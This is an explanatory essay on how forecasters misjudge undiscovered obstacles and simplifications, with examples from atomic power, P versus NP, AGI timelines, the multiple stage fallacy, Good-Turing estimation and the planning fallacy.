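# Optimist and pessimist bias in judging whether undiscovered obstacles or simplifications will appear

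## What enthusiasts and pessimists assume about discoveries not yet made

A forecast about a hard goal, such as curing a disease or proving a theorem, depends partly on known facts and partly on a guess about facts nobody has discovered yet. Some of these would make the goal harder to reach, and others would make it easier. Optimists may assume there will be no unexpected obstacles, pessimists may assume there will be many, and both may forget that some discoveries help.

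Suppose two physicists in 1930 disagree about whether people will ever draw useful power from the atom. They agree on everything known at the time, including that the nucleus holds an enormous store of energy and that every known way of extracting it uses more energy than it releases. One expects somebody to find a reaction that releases more than it uses, while the other expects that nobody will. Neither can cite an experiment that would settle the matter, because they disagree only about experiments that nobody has done.

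The second physicist had a real counterpart in Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom and who mocked people who predicted atomic power. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told the story in a 1962 essay, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reproduces. Rutherford died in 1937, five years before the first chain reaction ran in Chicago.

An *undiscovered obstacle* is a fact not yet known that would make a goal slower, more expensive or harder to reach. Many goals can be reached by several *routes*, and an obstacle that closes one completely is a *blocking discovery*. An *undiscovered simplification* is a fact or method not yet known that would make the goal much easier to reach. For atomic power, the simplification was uranium fission. When a heavy nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that split other nuclei, so the process sustains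 itself. An *enthusiast* expects people to reach the goal, and a *pessimist* expects them not to, or only much later, regardless of what either hopes for.

A forecaster can make four assumptions about what remains to be found.

| Still to be found | Forecast for atomic power, made in 1930 |
|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | No atomic power, since the known reactions lose energy |
| Only obstacles | No atomic power, with even more confidence |
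| Only simplifications | Atomic power, probably cheap and soon |
| Both | Depends on how many of each there are and how much they matter |

The first row's assumption that nothing remains to be found can favour either side, because it judges the goal only by what is known today. In 1930 it favoured the pessimist, but it favours the enthusiast when a bridge's designers have finished the drawings and see no difficulty. Rutherford went wrong simply by assuming that no reactions would be added to the known list, without imagining any extra obstacle.

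The history of nuclear power included both an unforeseen discovery and an unforeseen obstacle. In the interview *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch told Joe Walker that a forecaster in 1900 could not have counted on nuclear energy. If the forecaster had somehow been told it was coming, the natural conclusion would have been that the world would burn much less coal and oil from the middle of the century, so carbon dioxide would not build up. That would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power. A political movement is a looser kind of obstacle than a fact of physics, but it makes the forecast just as wrong. Deutsch concludes that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would amount to having already made it. A forecaster can accept this and still ask how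 often surprises occur and whether they tend to help or hinder progress.

### P versus NP, and the brain

P versus NP is an open question about what computers can do quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* explains it with a housing problem. Four hundred students want a hundred dormitory places, and the dean has a list of pairs of students who can't both get in. If a colleague proposes a hundred names, checking them is easy, because they form only 4,950 pairs to compare with the dean's list. Finding a hundred acceptable names from scratch looks much harder. The number of possible selections is 97 digits long and exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe, so no computer could ever try them all.

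NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and it includes the housing problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that as the size *n* of the problem grows, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The time needed to try every selection grows much faster than that. Doubling both the applicants and the places raises the number of selections from a 97-digit number to a 194-digit one. Everything in P is also in NP, but it was still unknown whether everything in NP is also in P on 3 December 2026, when Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that researchers generally think the two classes differ.

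If P and NP turn out to be the same, then a fast method for the dormitory housing problem exists and nobody has found it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* that a fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including colouring maps and finding the shortest route through a list of cities, would yield a fast method for all of them. Learning from data would also become easy, since a computer could find the smallest program that fits the data, and Fortnow expects this to improve translation and weather forecasts. But he notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. A running time of *n* to the thousandth power, for example, would satisfy the definition but have no practical use. So a proof that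 P=NP counts as an undiscovered simplification for practical work only if it comes with a usable algorithm.

The same kind of question arises for anyone who wants to explain how the brain thinks, or to build a machine that thinks in the same way. Suppose that most of the brain's tens of billions of nerve cells form copies of one small circuit, and that all the copies learn by the same rule, so that the part for sight differs from the part for speech mainly in the signals it receives. A researcher who understood one copy would then understand much of the rest, and could describe the whole by giving the circuit, the learning rule and a plan of the wiring. That would be a very large simplification for either goal. Evolution may instead have built hundreds of special mechanisms that researchers would have to work out separately. Or single cells may do far more computing than current models allow,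 which would be an obstacle. Nobody has settled which of these is closest to the truth.

### How the goal decides the label

A proof that P≠NP would be a triumph for the mathematician who found it but a blocking discovery for algorithm designers, because it would rule out a method that is fast on every case of the housing problem. Methods that fail on the worst cases could still do very well on the cases people care about. For example, Fortnow describes how Bill Cook and his colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists, although the problem belongs to the same hard family and the number of possible tours has more than 211,000 digits.

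Online encryption depends on problems whose answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. If a proof that P=NP produced a usable algorithm, it would help companies plan delivery routes but would also break the encryption that banks rely on.

What a person expects may have little to do with what they want. Fortnow is a pessimist in two respects: he firmly believes that P≠NP, and he expects no proof of it in his lifetime. Yet he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he would prefer P=NP with an efficient algorithm, because its help in curing diseases and solving other hard problems matters more to him than the loss of cryptography. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch answered that civilisation would first have to get through a period of broken codes, and had doubts about how well that would go. They disagreed about whether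 the discovery would be welcome, which is a separate question from whether it will happen.

Other people show the opposite combination, thinking a technology achievable but dreading it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, respond to the charge of pessimism in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When they call themselves optimistic about a technology, they mean they think it is more promising than the average person does. Someone who holds this combination of views about superintelligence is an enthusiast about the goal of building it, though the word may sound odd.

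A hopeful belief can also be worth acting on for reasons unrelated to how likely it is to be true. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, Michael Nielsen admits to a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm and says he likes the idea mainly because it is optimistic. He argues that in research, unjustified optimism often produces more than better-justified pessimism, because the optimist sets out and tries things. That may well be good advice for choosing a project, but it gives a forecaster no reason to raise the probability that the project will succeed.

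### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

Clarke gave an early account of how pessimists go wrong in two chapters of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), both titled "Hazards of Prophecy". The first, which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), deals with the *failure of nerve*, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see what follows from them. In 1926 a Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gramme of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity. A gramme of nitroglycerine holds less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that shooting at the moon was basically impossible. Correcting him required no new discovery, because the fuel itself does not have to escape. It can burn close to the Earth and pass its energy to a much smaller payload, so the shortfall only means that a rocket must carry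 far more fuel than cargo.

In what Clarke calls a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster handles the available facts correctly but does not admit that vital, undiscovered ones might exist. Clarke's examples include Rutherford and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could determine the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemistry. The spectroscope, which identifies substances by the light they give off or absorb, proved Comte wrong. Clarke faults him for saying "never", though he accepts that nobody could have imagined the instrument.

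The astronomer Simon Newcomb falls between the enthusiasts and the pessimists. At about the time the Wright brothers were building a powered aeroplane, he argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would carry people long distances through the air, though he granted that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might change that. He allowed for an undiscovered simplification but was still wrong, because the Wrights did not need one.

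Clarke's cases are weak evidence about pessimists in general, because he looked for people whose predictions had failed and did not count the times an expert said "impossible" and was right. He also has no matching name for the enthusiast who overlooks an obstacle, though one of his own cases, Charles Babbage, seems to need one. Babbage spent decades and £17,000 of government money on a mechanical computer that he never finished, because, on Clarke's account, nobody at the time could make the cogs and gears precisely enough. Clarke says that Babbage's failure was not one of imagination and lay in "being born a hundred years too soon", but he makes no such allowance for Rutherford, who missed the chain reaction by five years.

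Clarke's own forecasts also tend to be optimistic. He held that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they desire it enough. In a talk from about 1970, he said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

### What would count as bias

Psychologists have no established name for this pair of errors, and the evidence about them is scattered across experiments on judgement, polls of mathematicians, records of building projects and collections of old forecasts. The term "optimism bias" covers one of the two. *Why we should all beware the optimism trap*, a 2022 column in The Times, applies it to investors and to David Cameron's belief that he could not lose the Brexit referendum. Aerospace contractors in the 1960s spoke of "unknown unknowns", or unk-unks, and usually meant problems. Deutsch comes closest to naming both errors. According to an article on the business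 site Bizcommunity, he contrasts "blind optimism", acting as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen, with "blind pessimism", which he identifies with the precautionary principle of avoiding whatever might do harm. But both terms describe how people act in the face of danger, and someone can be very cautious about a new technology and still estimate its chances accurately.

A single wrong forecast is poor evidence of bias. Rutherford's doubt may have been reasonable given what he knew, even if his mockery was not. A long record is better evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a ten per cent chance to each of fifty unrelated breakthroughs. About five should happen, and two or eight would be ordinary luck. If twenty-five happen, the forecaster leans towards pessimism. If none happen, the forecaster probably leans towards enthusiasm, since luck alone would produce that result about once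 in two hundred such records. The test works only if somebody chose the fifty cases before knowing how they came out, so it can't be applied to Clarke's cases, which he chose afterwards.

Bias can also show in how a person weighs evidence, even before any outcome is known. The computer scientists Emanuele Viola and Richard Lipton had pointed to past surprises in their field as a reason to take P=NP seriously. In a post on Computational Complexity (2018), Fortnow complained that they were picking out a few results and ignoring the vast majority of theorems, which went as expected, like someone who cites past lottery winners as a reason to think his own ticket will win. His complaint is fair only if the vast majority of theorems did go as expected.

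Giving unequal weight to two similar-looking pieces of evidence does not by itself show bias. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for the hard problems in NP, and nobody has proved that none exists. In *Reasons to believe*, Scott Aaronson treats the missing algorithm as evidence that P≠NP, but does not treat the missing proof as equal evidence that P=NP. He argues that if P equalled NP, it would be hard to explain why nobody had yet found the algorithm. If P does not equal NP, the missing proof is unsurprising, because proving that every possible method fails is much harder than producing one that works, and researchers can list specific difficulties that any such proof would have to overcome. Anyone who disagrees can dispute his claim about proofs without asking which answer he was hoping for.

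## What probability theory says about surprises not yet met

Aaronson's contrast between finding one method that works and ruling out every method applies to many forecasts besides P versus NP. An argument is *conjunctive* if reaching the goal requires every item on a list to go right, and *disjunctive* if any one is enough. Most real goals mix the two, and enthusiasts and pessimists often disagree more about the mixture than about the difficulty of any one item.

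### Required steps and alternative routes

Suppose a goal requires ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A pessimist can therefore agree that each step will probably work and still expect the whole effort to fail.

An enthusiast may reply that engineers can try each step in three different ways. If each way also has an 80% chance of working, and the three fail independently, a step fails only when all three do, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. The chance of getting through all ten steps then rises to 92%.

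Both calculations leave out the possibility of an obstacle common to all the routes, such as a law of physics that none of the methods can get around. If there is a 30% chance of such an obstacle, the 92% applies only to the other 70% of cases, and the overall chance falls to 65%. Even a hundred methods for each step could not raise the overall chance above 70%.

The dispute often depends on whether the ways through a step succeed or fail independently. If all three always succeed or fail together, having three is no better than having one, and the chance of reaching the goal drops back to 11%. Two people can agree that every method has an 80% chance of working and still give estimates of reaching the goal as far apart as 11% and 92%.

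Dependence between steps has the opposite effect. Suppose the forecaster's 80% is an average over two equally likely possibilities: either the field is easier than it looks and every step has a 95% chance, or it is harder and every step has a 65% chance. The first step still has an 80% chance, but the chance of completing all ten is now 31%, nearly three times the original figure. Early successes are evidence that the field is easier, and after nine of them the chance of a tenth is 94%. A shared cause therefore makes success more likely when it links steps that must all succeed, but less likely when it links alternative routes. People judge such combined probabilities badly even in simple experiments, so intuition about the overall chance is a poor check on the calculation.

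### A forecast made of ten required events

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the conjunctive method to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They entered the paper in a contest by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they stress is a much higher bar than AI that surpasses people but is expensive or uneven. They listed ten events and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

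| Event, by 2043 | Chance, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
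| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

None of these figures looks extreme, but their product is 0.4%. For the goal to have a 50% chance by 2043, the ten events would need probabilities averaging about 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance by 2100 at 41%, so a good part of their pessimism is about timing. They ask in the paper whether their framework is a trick, and they compare the future to a foggy forest where a walker cannot see all the paths or obstacles.

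*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* drew long criticism in a forum discussion, much of it from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He thought the estimate needlessly required several conditions all to hold, when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms, for example, need fewer chips. He compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its average at one in thirty-two, on the grounds that each quantity would have to exceed its own average. The correct chance is one half, because a large surplus in one quantity can cover a shortfall in another. Christiano later conceded that the paper considers very efficient algorithms in its section on costs, but he still objected to its overall structure.

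Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional. He and his co-author would have given the growth in chip production far less than 46% if they had not already assumed success at the earlier steps. Conditioning accounts for the links between steps, but it does not fully answer Christiano, because it gives the correct chance that all five quantities are above average, and the question was about their sum.

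The two also disagreed about the wars, pandemics and depressions. Sanders pointed out that the 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay the goal past 2043, which leaves room for wars that do little harm. Christiano replied that a war is then just one consideration that lengthens the timetable, and that a fair list would include considerations that shorten it. Another commenter thought a conflict over Taiwan might speed up AI, and put the chance of that at perhaps 20%. Christiano's objection is good in principle, because a list with rows for delays but none for speedups ignores undiscovered simplifications. But it makes little difference to this forecast, since deleting all five rows about delays raises the answer only from 0.4% to 1.1%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is much higher has to reject some of the five technical estimates.

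### One route is enough

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that technology is usually disjunctive, meaning that a technology needs only one way to succeed, while "to fail it must fail in all ways". A fault in one design shows that the design needs changing, but engineers can replace the faulty part, do without it, or redefine the problem so that they no longer need it. Critics of the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloons could have said correctly that a balloon would never fly as a bird does, but they would have been wrong to conclude that people would never fly.

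Branwen's main examples are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Both pursued several methods at once, each with formidable difficulties, on the reasoning that at least one would work. He adds that money was not a constraint, which matters because a route raises the chance of success only if somebody can afford to try it. An obstacle common to every method could still have stopped the Manhattan Project. Every method of making the explosive relied on a fast enough chain reaction, and if that had been physically impossible, having several ways to refine uranium would not have helped.

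Branwen chose these cases knowing that the goal was reached in most of them, as it was in most of Clarke's failed prophecies. They show that a fault in one route is weak evidence that the goal is unreachable, but they can't show how often all the routes fail.

He accepts the conjunctive argument in two situations. The first is when a law of physics or information theory rules out the goal, because then the number of routes does not matter. His example is cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A proof that the brain loses all the relevant information within minutes or hours of death would be a valid objection. The second is when every route passes through one very hard step.

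Branwen compares two proposed ways of producing a human genome with many chosen traits. The first would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again over many generations, selecting among embryos each time. He thinks there is probably only one workable procedure for those conversions, so the plan fails if that procedure does. The second would assemble the genome from chemical parts, which laboratories can join in several competing ways. He expected the assembly plan to succeed sooner, despite the other plan's considerable head start.

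A long list of possible routes to success can mislead as badly as a long list of required steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post signed TFD, points out that small overestimates add up when a forecaster combines many alternatives. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, because that sounds modest, will get 65%. TFD notes that people rarely do this calculation explicitly and usually just say that the case is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate unstated.

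### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to the reference article *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Silver named six stages that Trump would have to pass, from a "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives about 1.6%.

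Trump's win alone does not show that 2% was wrong, since some 2% forecasts should come true. Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, pointed to a better test. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave about 74%. Trump's months of wins were good reason to raise his chances at the remaining stages, and Silver's multiplication did not allow for that.

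Yudkowsky identifies three errors that tend to occur together:

1. Forecasters judge each later stage as the world looks today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already succeeded. Even people who know this rule usually adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one does.
2. They treat optional stages as required. Trump won enough delegates at the fifth stage that the expected fight at the convention never took place.
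3. They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so that adding stages drives the product down whatever the truth is. A motivated sceptic has a reason to add more.

People who have read about overconfidence and learned to distrust a probability of 95% may be the most reluctant to give extreme figures. Yudkowsky advises never using the method.

*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports Silver's own, less sweeping explanation, that he had presented subjective odds as percentages without a formal model behind them, which he regretted. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so there was little history to build a model on. Silver later thought his starting estimate should have been 10% to 12%, as Wang (2016) recounts in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. To get 12% from six stages, he would have needed an average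 of 70% at each instead of 50%, so a modest error repeated six times made the forecast several times too low.

Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long list of probabilities to estimate his own chance of being revived by cryonics. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. His main route was to scan the preserved brain and run it as a computer simulation. He had looked for other routes and found none that mattered. He gave reviving the body itself less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are so toxic. He had hoped that cryonics would work, and had decided before calculating how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

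Kaufman admitted that his first version had too many entries for "other" problems, which alone gave a 75% chance of failure. Such entries sensibly allow for undiscovered obstacles, but they are easy to count twice. A strict chain contains only things that can go wrong, so it has no equivalent entry for something unexpected going right. To allow for undiscovered simplifications, a forecaster has to raise the chances of success at individual steps or add a separate route around them.

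Kaufman's best example of multiplying stages is the *conversion funnel*, which online shops use to estimate sales. Suppose 20% of visitors open a product page, 25% of those put something in the basket, and 40% of those pay. Multiplying these rates gives 2% of visitors who buy. The method works well here because there is one route to a purchase and the shop has measured each rate among people who passed the previous stage. The conditional probabilities therefore come from counts rather than from imagining a surprising world. Forecasts of one-off technologies rarely meet these conditions.

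Merging the stages can also mislead a forecaster. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities and got about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He acknowledged the biases of long chains, and that catastrophe could come without all six premises being true, so he would have added a percentage point or two. But he warned that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. When he rewrote the argument with three premises, he again got about 5%, though he doubted that this did much to remove the bias of the longer chain, since he was used to thinking in six. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

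People who expect disaster can also be accused of the multiple stage fallacy. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, one character argues that some two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and that nobody will get every safeguard right the first time. The other answers that this argument might commit the same fallacy. If the true chance of success is 90%, somebody can split success into 24 parts, give each a generous-sounding 95%, and arrive at 29%. Each part would need 99.6% to give the right answer.

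A commenter on the dialogue replied that the multiplication rule is correct. For any events A, B and C, the chance that all three happen is exactly P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Errors come from treating optional steps as required, or from conditioning too weakly. As an example of proper conditioning, the commenter said that a team is less likely to prevent problem D if it noticed problems A, B and C only after they had occurred, and more likely to if it prevented all three.

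That verdict on the method seems right. Yudkowsky offers two examples, and Kaufman disputes one of them. Kaufman also asked for a record of how well long chains of probabilities have performed across many technologies, but nobody in the exchange produced one. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. A chain is the right model when each step is necessary, with no practical way around it, and the forecaster can say what success at the earlier steps would imply about the later ones.

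A pessimist's argument can also depend on several premises all being true. If five independent premises each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be a 33% chance that all five were. *Complexity no Bar to AI* examines the argument that computational difficulty will keep the effects of AI small. This argument requires, among other things, that most tasks facing an intelligent agent are in classes as hard as the hardest problems in NP, that such tasks are solvable only when small, and that solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly larger rewards. Branwen doubts all of these premises. A proof that P=NP would undermine the claim about difficulty, but he considers this one of the least important ways around it in practice. Approximation matters more. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.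 Even if a pessimist's argument fails, the goal may still be unachievable for other reasons.

### How surprises change the expected date

Most forecasts about hard goals concern time as well as success. A simple model shows what happens when a forecaster forgets one kind of surprise. Suppose the known work on a project takes ten years. Undiscovered obstacles and undiscovered simplifications turn up at random and independently, with two of each expected. Every obstacle multiplies the total time by 1.5, and every simplification divides it by 1.5. If *H* is the number of obstacles and *S* the number of simplifications, then

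time = 10 × 1.5^(*H* − *S*) years.

The numbers *H* and *S* follow the Poisson distribution, the standard one for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. When each expected number is two, the chance of meeting no obstacles is *e*⁻², or 13.5%, so an enthusiast who plans on meeting none will be right less than one time in seven. The chance of meeting neither an obstacle nor a simplification is under 2%.

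| Surprises the forecaster includes | Median time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
| Obstacles and simplifications | 10 years | 14.0 years |
| Simplifications only | 4.4 years | 5.1 years |
| Obstacles only | 22.5 years | 27.2 years |

The median, or middle outcome, stays at ten years when the forecaster includes both kinds of surprise, because each kind is equally likely to outnumber the other. Leaving out the obstacles lowers the median to less than five years, and leaving out the simplifications raises it to more than twenty. In this model, a forecaster who ignores all surprises gets a better median than one who allows for only one kind.

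The mean rises to 14 years because an obstacle adds more time than a simplification saves, even though they multiply and divide by the same factor. An obstacle turns ten years into 15, adding five, while a simplification turns ten years into 6.7, saving only 3.3. If exactly one of them occurred, with equal chances, the average would be 10.8 years. The average rises further when more surprises are expected. For a Poisson number with an expected value of two, the average effect of repeatedly multiplying by *r* is *e*^(2(*r* − 1)). Obstacles therefore multiply the mean by *e*¹ = 2.72, and simplifications multiply it by *e*^(−2/3) = 0.51. Together they turn ten years into 14.0.

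So even a planner with no bias about surprises would see projects take longer on average than the known work alone would require. This explains some overruns without the persistent underestimation in Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. An average overrun therefore does not by itself prove that planners forgot the obstacles. Stronger evidence would be far more than half of all projects running past the planner's median estimate.

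Surprises also make very early and very late dates more likely. With no surprises, the project has no chance of finishing within three years and is certain to finish within thirty. With both kinds, it has a 10% chance of finishing within three years and a 10% chance of taking more than thirty. Christiano made a similar point about the forecast for 2043. He thought disruptions usually slow technology down, but that extra uncertainty tends to raise very small probabilities.

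The model does not handle a blocking discovery well. An obstacle that multiplies the time by 1.5 has an opposite that divides it by 1.5, but if the only route closes for good, the time becomes infinite. The nearest opposite would be learning that somebody has already solved the problem, which saves at most the ten years of work. Even a 1% chance of a total block makes the mean infinite, while a 5% chance leaves the median at ten years. In such cases, the chance of success by a particular date is more useful than an average. If a second route would take forty years, a 5% chance of losing the first raises the mean only from 14.0 to 15.3 years.

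The model also applies each surprise to the whole project, though a surprise's effect depends on when it occurs. A simplification found nine years into a ten-year project can save at most one year, while an obstacle found then can force the team to start again. However, a project that runs late has more time to benefit from other people's discoveries.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of surprise

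The model assumed two surprises of each kind, but a real forecaster would have to estimate these numbers. Forecasters can use records of similar projects to estimate rates for the kinds of surprise that have occurred before. They can also use the records to learn something about kinds that have never occurred, through a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

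To estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, the Good-Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose a laboratory has logged forty surprises. Twelve were contaminated samples, ten were late deliveries, nine were broken instruments and three were sudden falls in the price of equipment. The other six were each the only one of their kind. Four of them did harm (a fire, a lawsuit, a recalled chemical and a rival's patent) and two helped (a published method that made one stage unnecessary and a free set of data). The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is therefore 6/40, or 15%.

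This works because the kind of an entry removed from the log will be missing from the other thirty-nine only if it happened once. Six entries are of kinds that happened once, so if the laboratory removes each entry in turn, the removed surprise will look new six times out of forty. By the same reasoning, there is an estimated 10% chance that the next surprise will be a new kind of obstacle and a 5% chance that it will be a new kind of help.

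The estimate depends on future surprises coming from the same mixture as past ones, so a log from routine projects is a poor guide to the first project of its type. The entries should also be independent, so six delays caused by one flood count as one entry. The laboratory has to fix its categories in advance, because finer categories produce more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate. With only forty entries, two or three more one-off events would change the estimate a good deal.

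Even under ideal conditions, the estimate gives only the chance that the next surprise will be new, not the chance that a surprise will happen at all or how much it will matter. It does not apply to a question like P versus NP, because nobody has a log of forty similar cases drawn from an unchanging source.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists often defend a fundamental theory by showing that it explains the evidence better than its rivals. This is good reasoning only if the true theory, or something close to it, is among those they have thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to argue that this condition often wasn't met. He argues that scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are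 probably in the same position, and calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*.

One of Stanford's main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. On this view, the parent's body produces the child's features. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered another explanation, in which parent and child resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material. That explanation was missing from the possibilities Darwin weighed, rather than one he had rejected.

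A leading reply, pressed by the philosopher Michael Devitt, is that science has improved. There are far more scientists than in Darwin's day, and they have better instruments and methods for finding and testing alternatives. If so, the failures of nineteenth-century biologists are weak evidence about the failure rate now. Stanford has answered that professional training, peer review and competition for grants may now discourage scientists from exploring theories far from the accepted ones.

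The same difficulty limits the Good-Turing estimate, since both inferences assume that the future resembles the sample. Devitt's reply is a good reason to lower the estimated rate of missed theories, but it falls well short of showing that the rate is now close to zero. Stanford's cases are evidence that a forecaster's list of known possibilities is often incomplete, but not that the missing ones are mostly obstacles or mostly simplifications. One new theory can supply both. Einstein's relativity ruled out every known way to travel faster than light, and it also explained how a small loss of mass in an atomic nucleus could release so much energy.

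### Why ignorance does not make the odds even

The *principle of indifference* gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one. It works for a fair die, whose six faces are alike. A forecaster who knows nothing about undiscovered obstacles or simplifications can use it to call the two equally likely, but other equally natural ways of dividing up the possibilities may give different probabilities.

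Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show in an appendix that starting odds that look neutral can be either 9% or 91%. A simple case gives the same figures. If ten things can each go right or wrong, a forecaster with no further information might treat all eleven possible totals, from zero to ten successes, as equally likely. A goal that needs all ten to go right then has a one in eleven chance, or 9%, while a goal that needs only one has a ten in eleven chance, or 91%. The forecaster knows equally little in both cases, and the odds differ only because the goals require different numbers of successes.

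The balance between obstacles and simplifications matters at least as much as the total number of surprises. In the timing model, if the forecaster still expects four surprises but thinks three will be obstacles and one a simplification, the median becomes 22.5 years. If the forecaster expects one obstacle and three simplifications, it is 4.4 years. An even split is also a claim about the world and needs evidence.

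There is usually some evidence about whether undiscovered facts are more likely to help or hurt. A finished design for a complicated machine has many parts that must work together, so an unexpected fact about one of them is more likely to do harm than good. Early research is often different, because scientists can ignore a method that fails and adopt any that works. As in Aaronson's argument about the missing algorithm, a long and fruitless search makes an easy shortcut less likely, whereas a field that hardly anyone has explored may still have some. Similarly, a team that has built and tested a full-size prototype has already met many of the obstacles that a team with only a drawing has yet to meet.

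## Experiments on how people judge obstacles and select evidence

A forecaster who combines probabilities correctly can still be wrong because they left out an obstacle. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people allow for obstacles they have not yet encountered, mostly by asking students about small tasks that ended within weeks or months.

### The planning fallacy

Academics often take a full briefcase home on Friday expecting to finish all the work in it, although they know they have never got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy*, which means confidently expecting a project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it on real tasks in five studies, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

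The first study involved 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted when they would hand in their thesis, giving a best guess, a date if everything went as well as it could, and a date if everything went as badly as it could.

| Date the student gave | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
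| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 4 of 37 |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 11 of 37 |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 18 of 37 |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had not finished two semesters later. Their best guesses were within a week of their best-case estimates, and more than half took longer than even their worst-case estimates. The guesses were still informative, because students who predicted longer times tended to take longer (correlation 0.77).

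A thesis is an unusual project, so the second study covered ordinary jobs such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, the 104 students expected their schoolwork to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. They expected other jobs to take 5.0 days, and those took 9.2. They were on average 74% sure of finishing their schoolwork by the dates they predicted, but they did so only 37% of the time. The researchers told some students that their predictions would be checked, and those students were just as optimistic, so the error was probably not an attempt to look good.

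In the third study, 78 students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the thoughts were plans, such as typing the work up on a parent's computer. Only 3% were about possible future problems, and 1% were about past problems. Most students could recall finishing late before, but they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that job. When explaining a friend's lateness, they gave causes that were more likely to recur.

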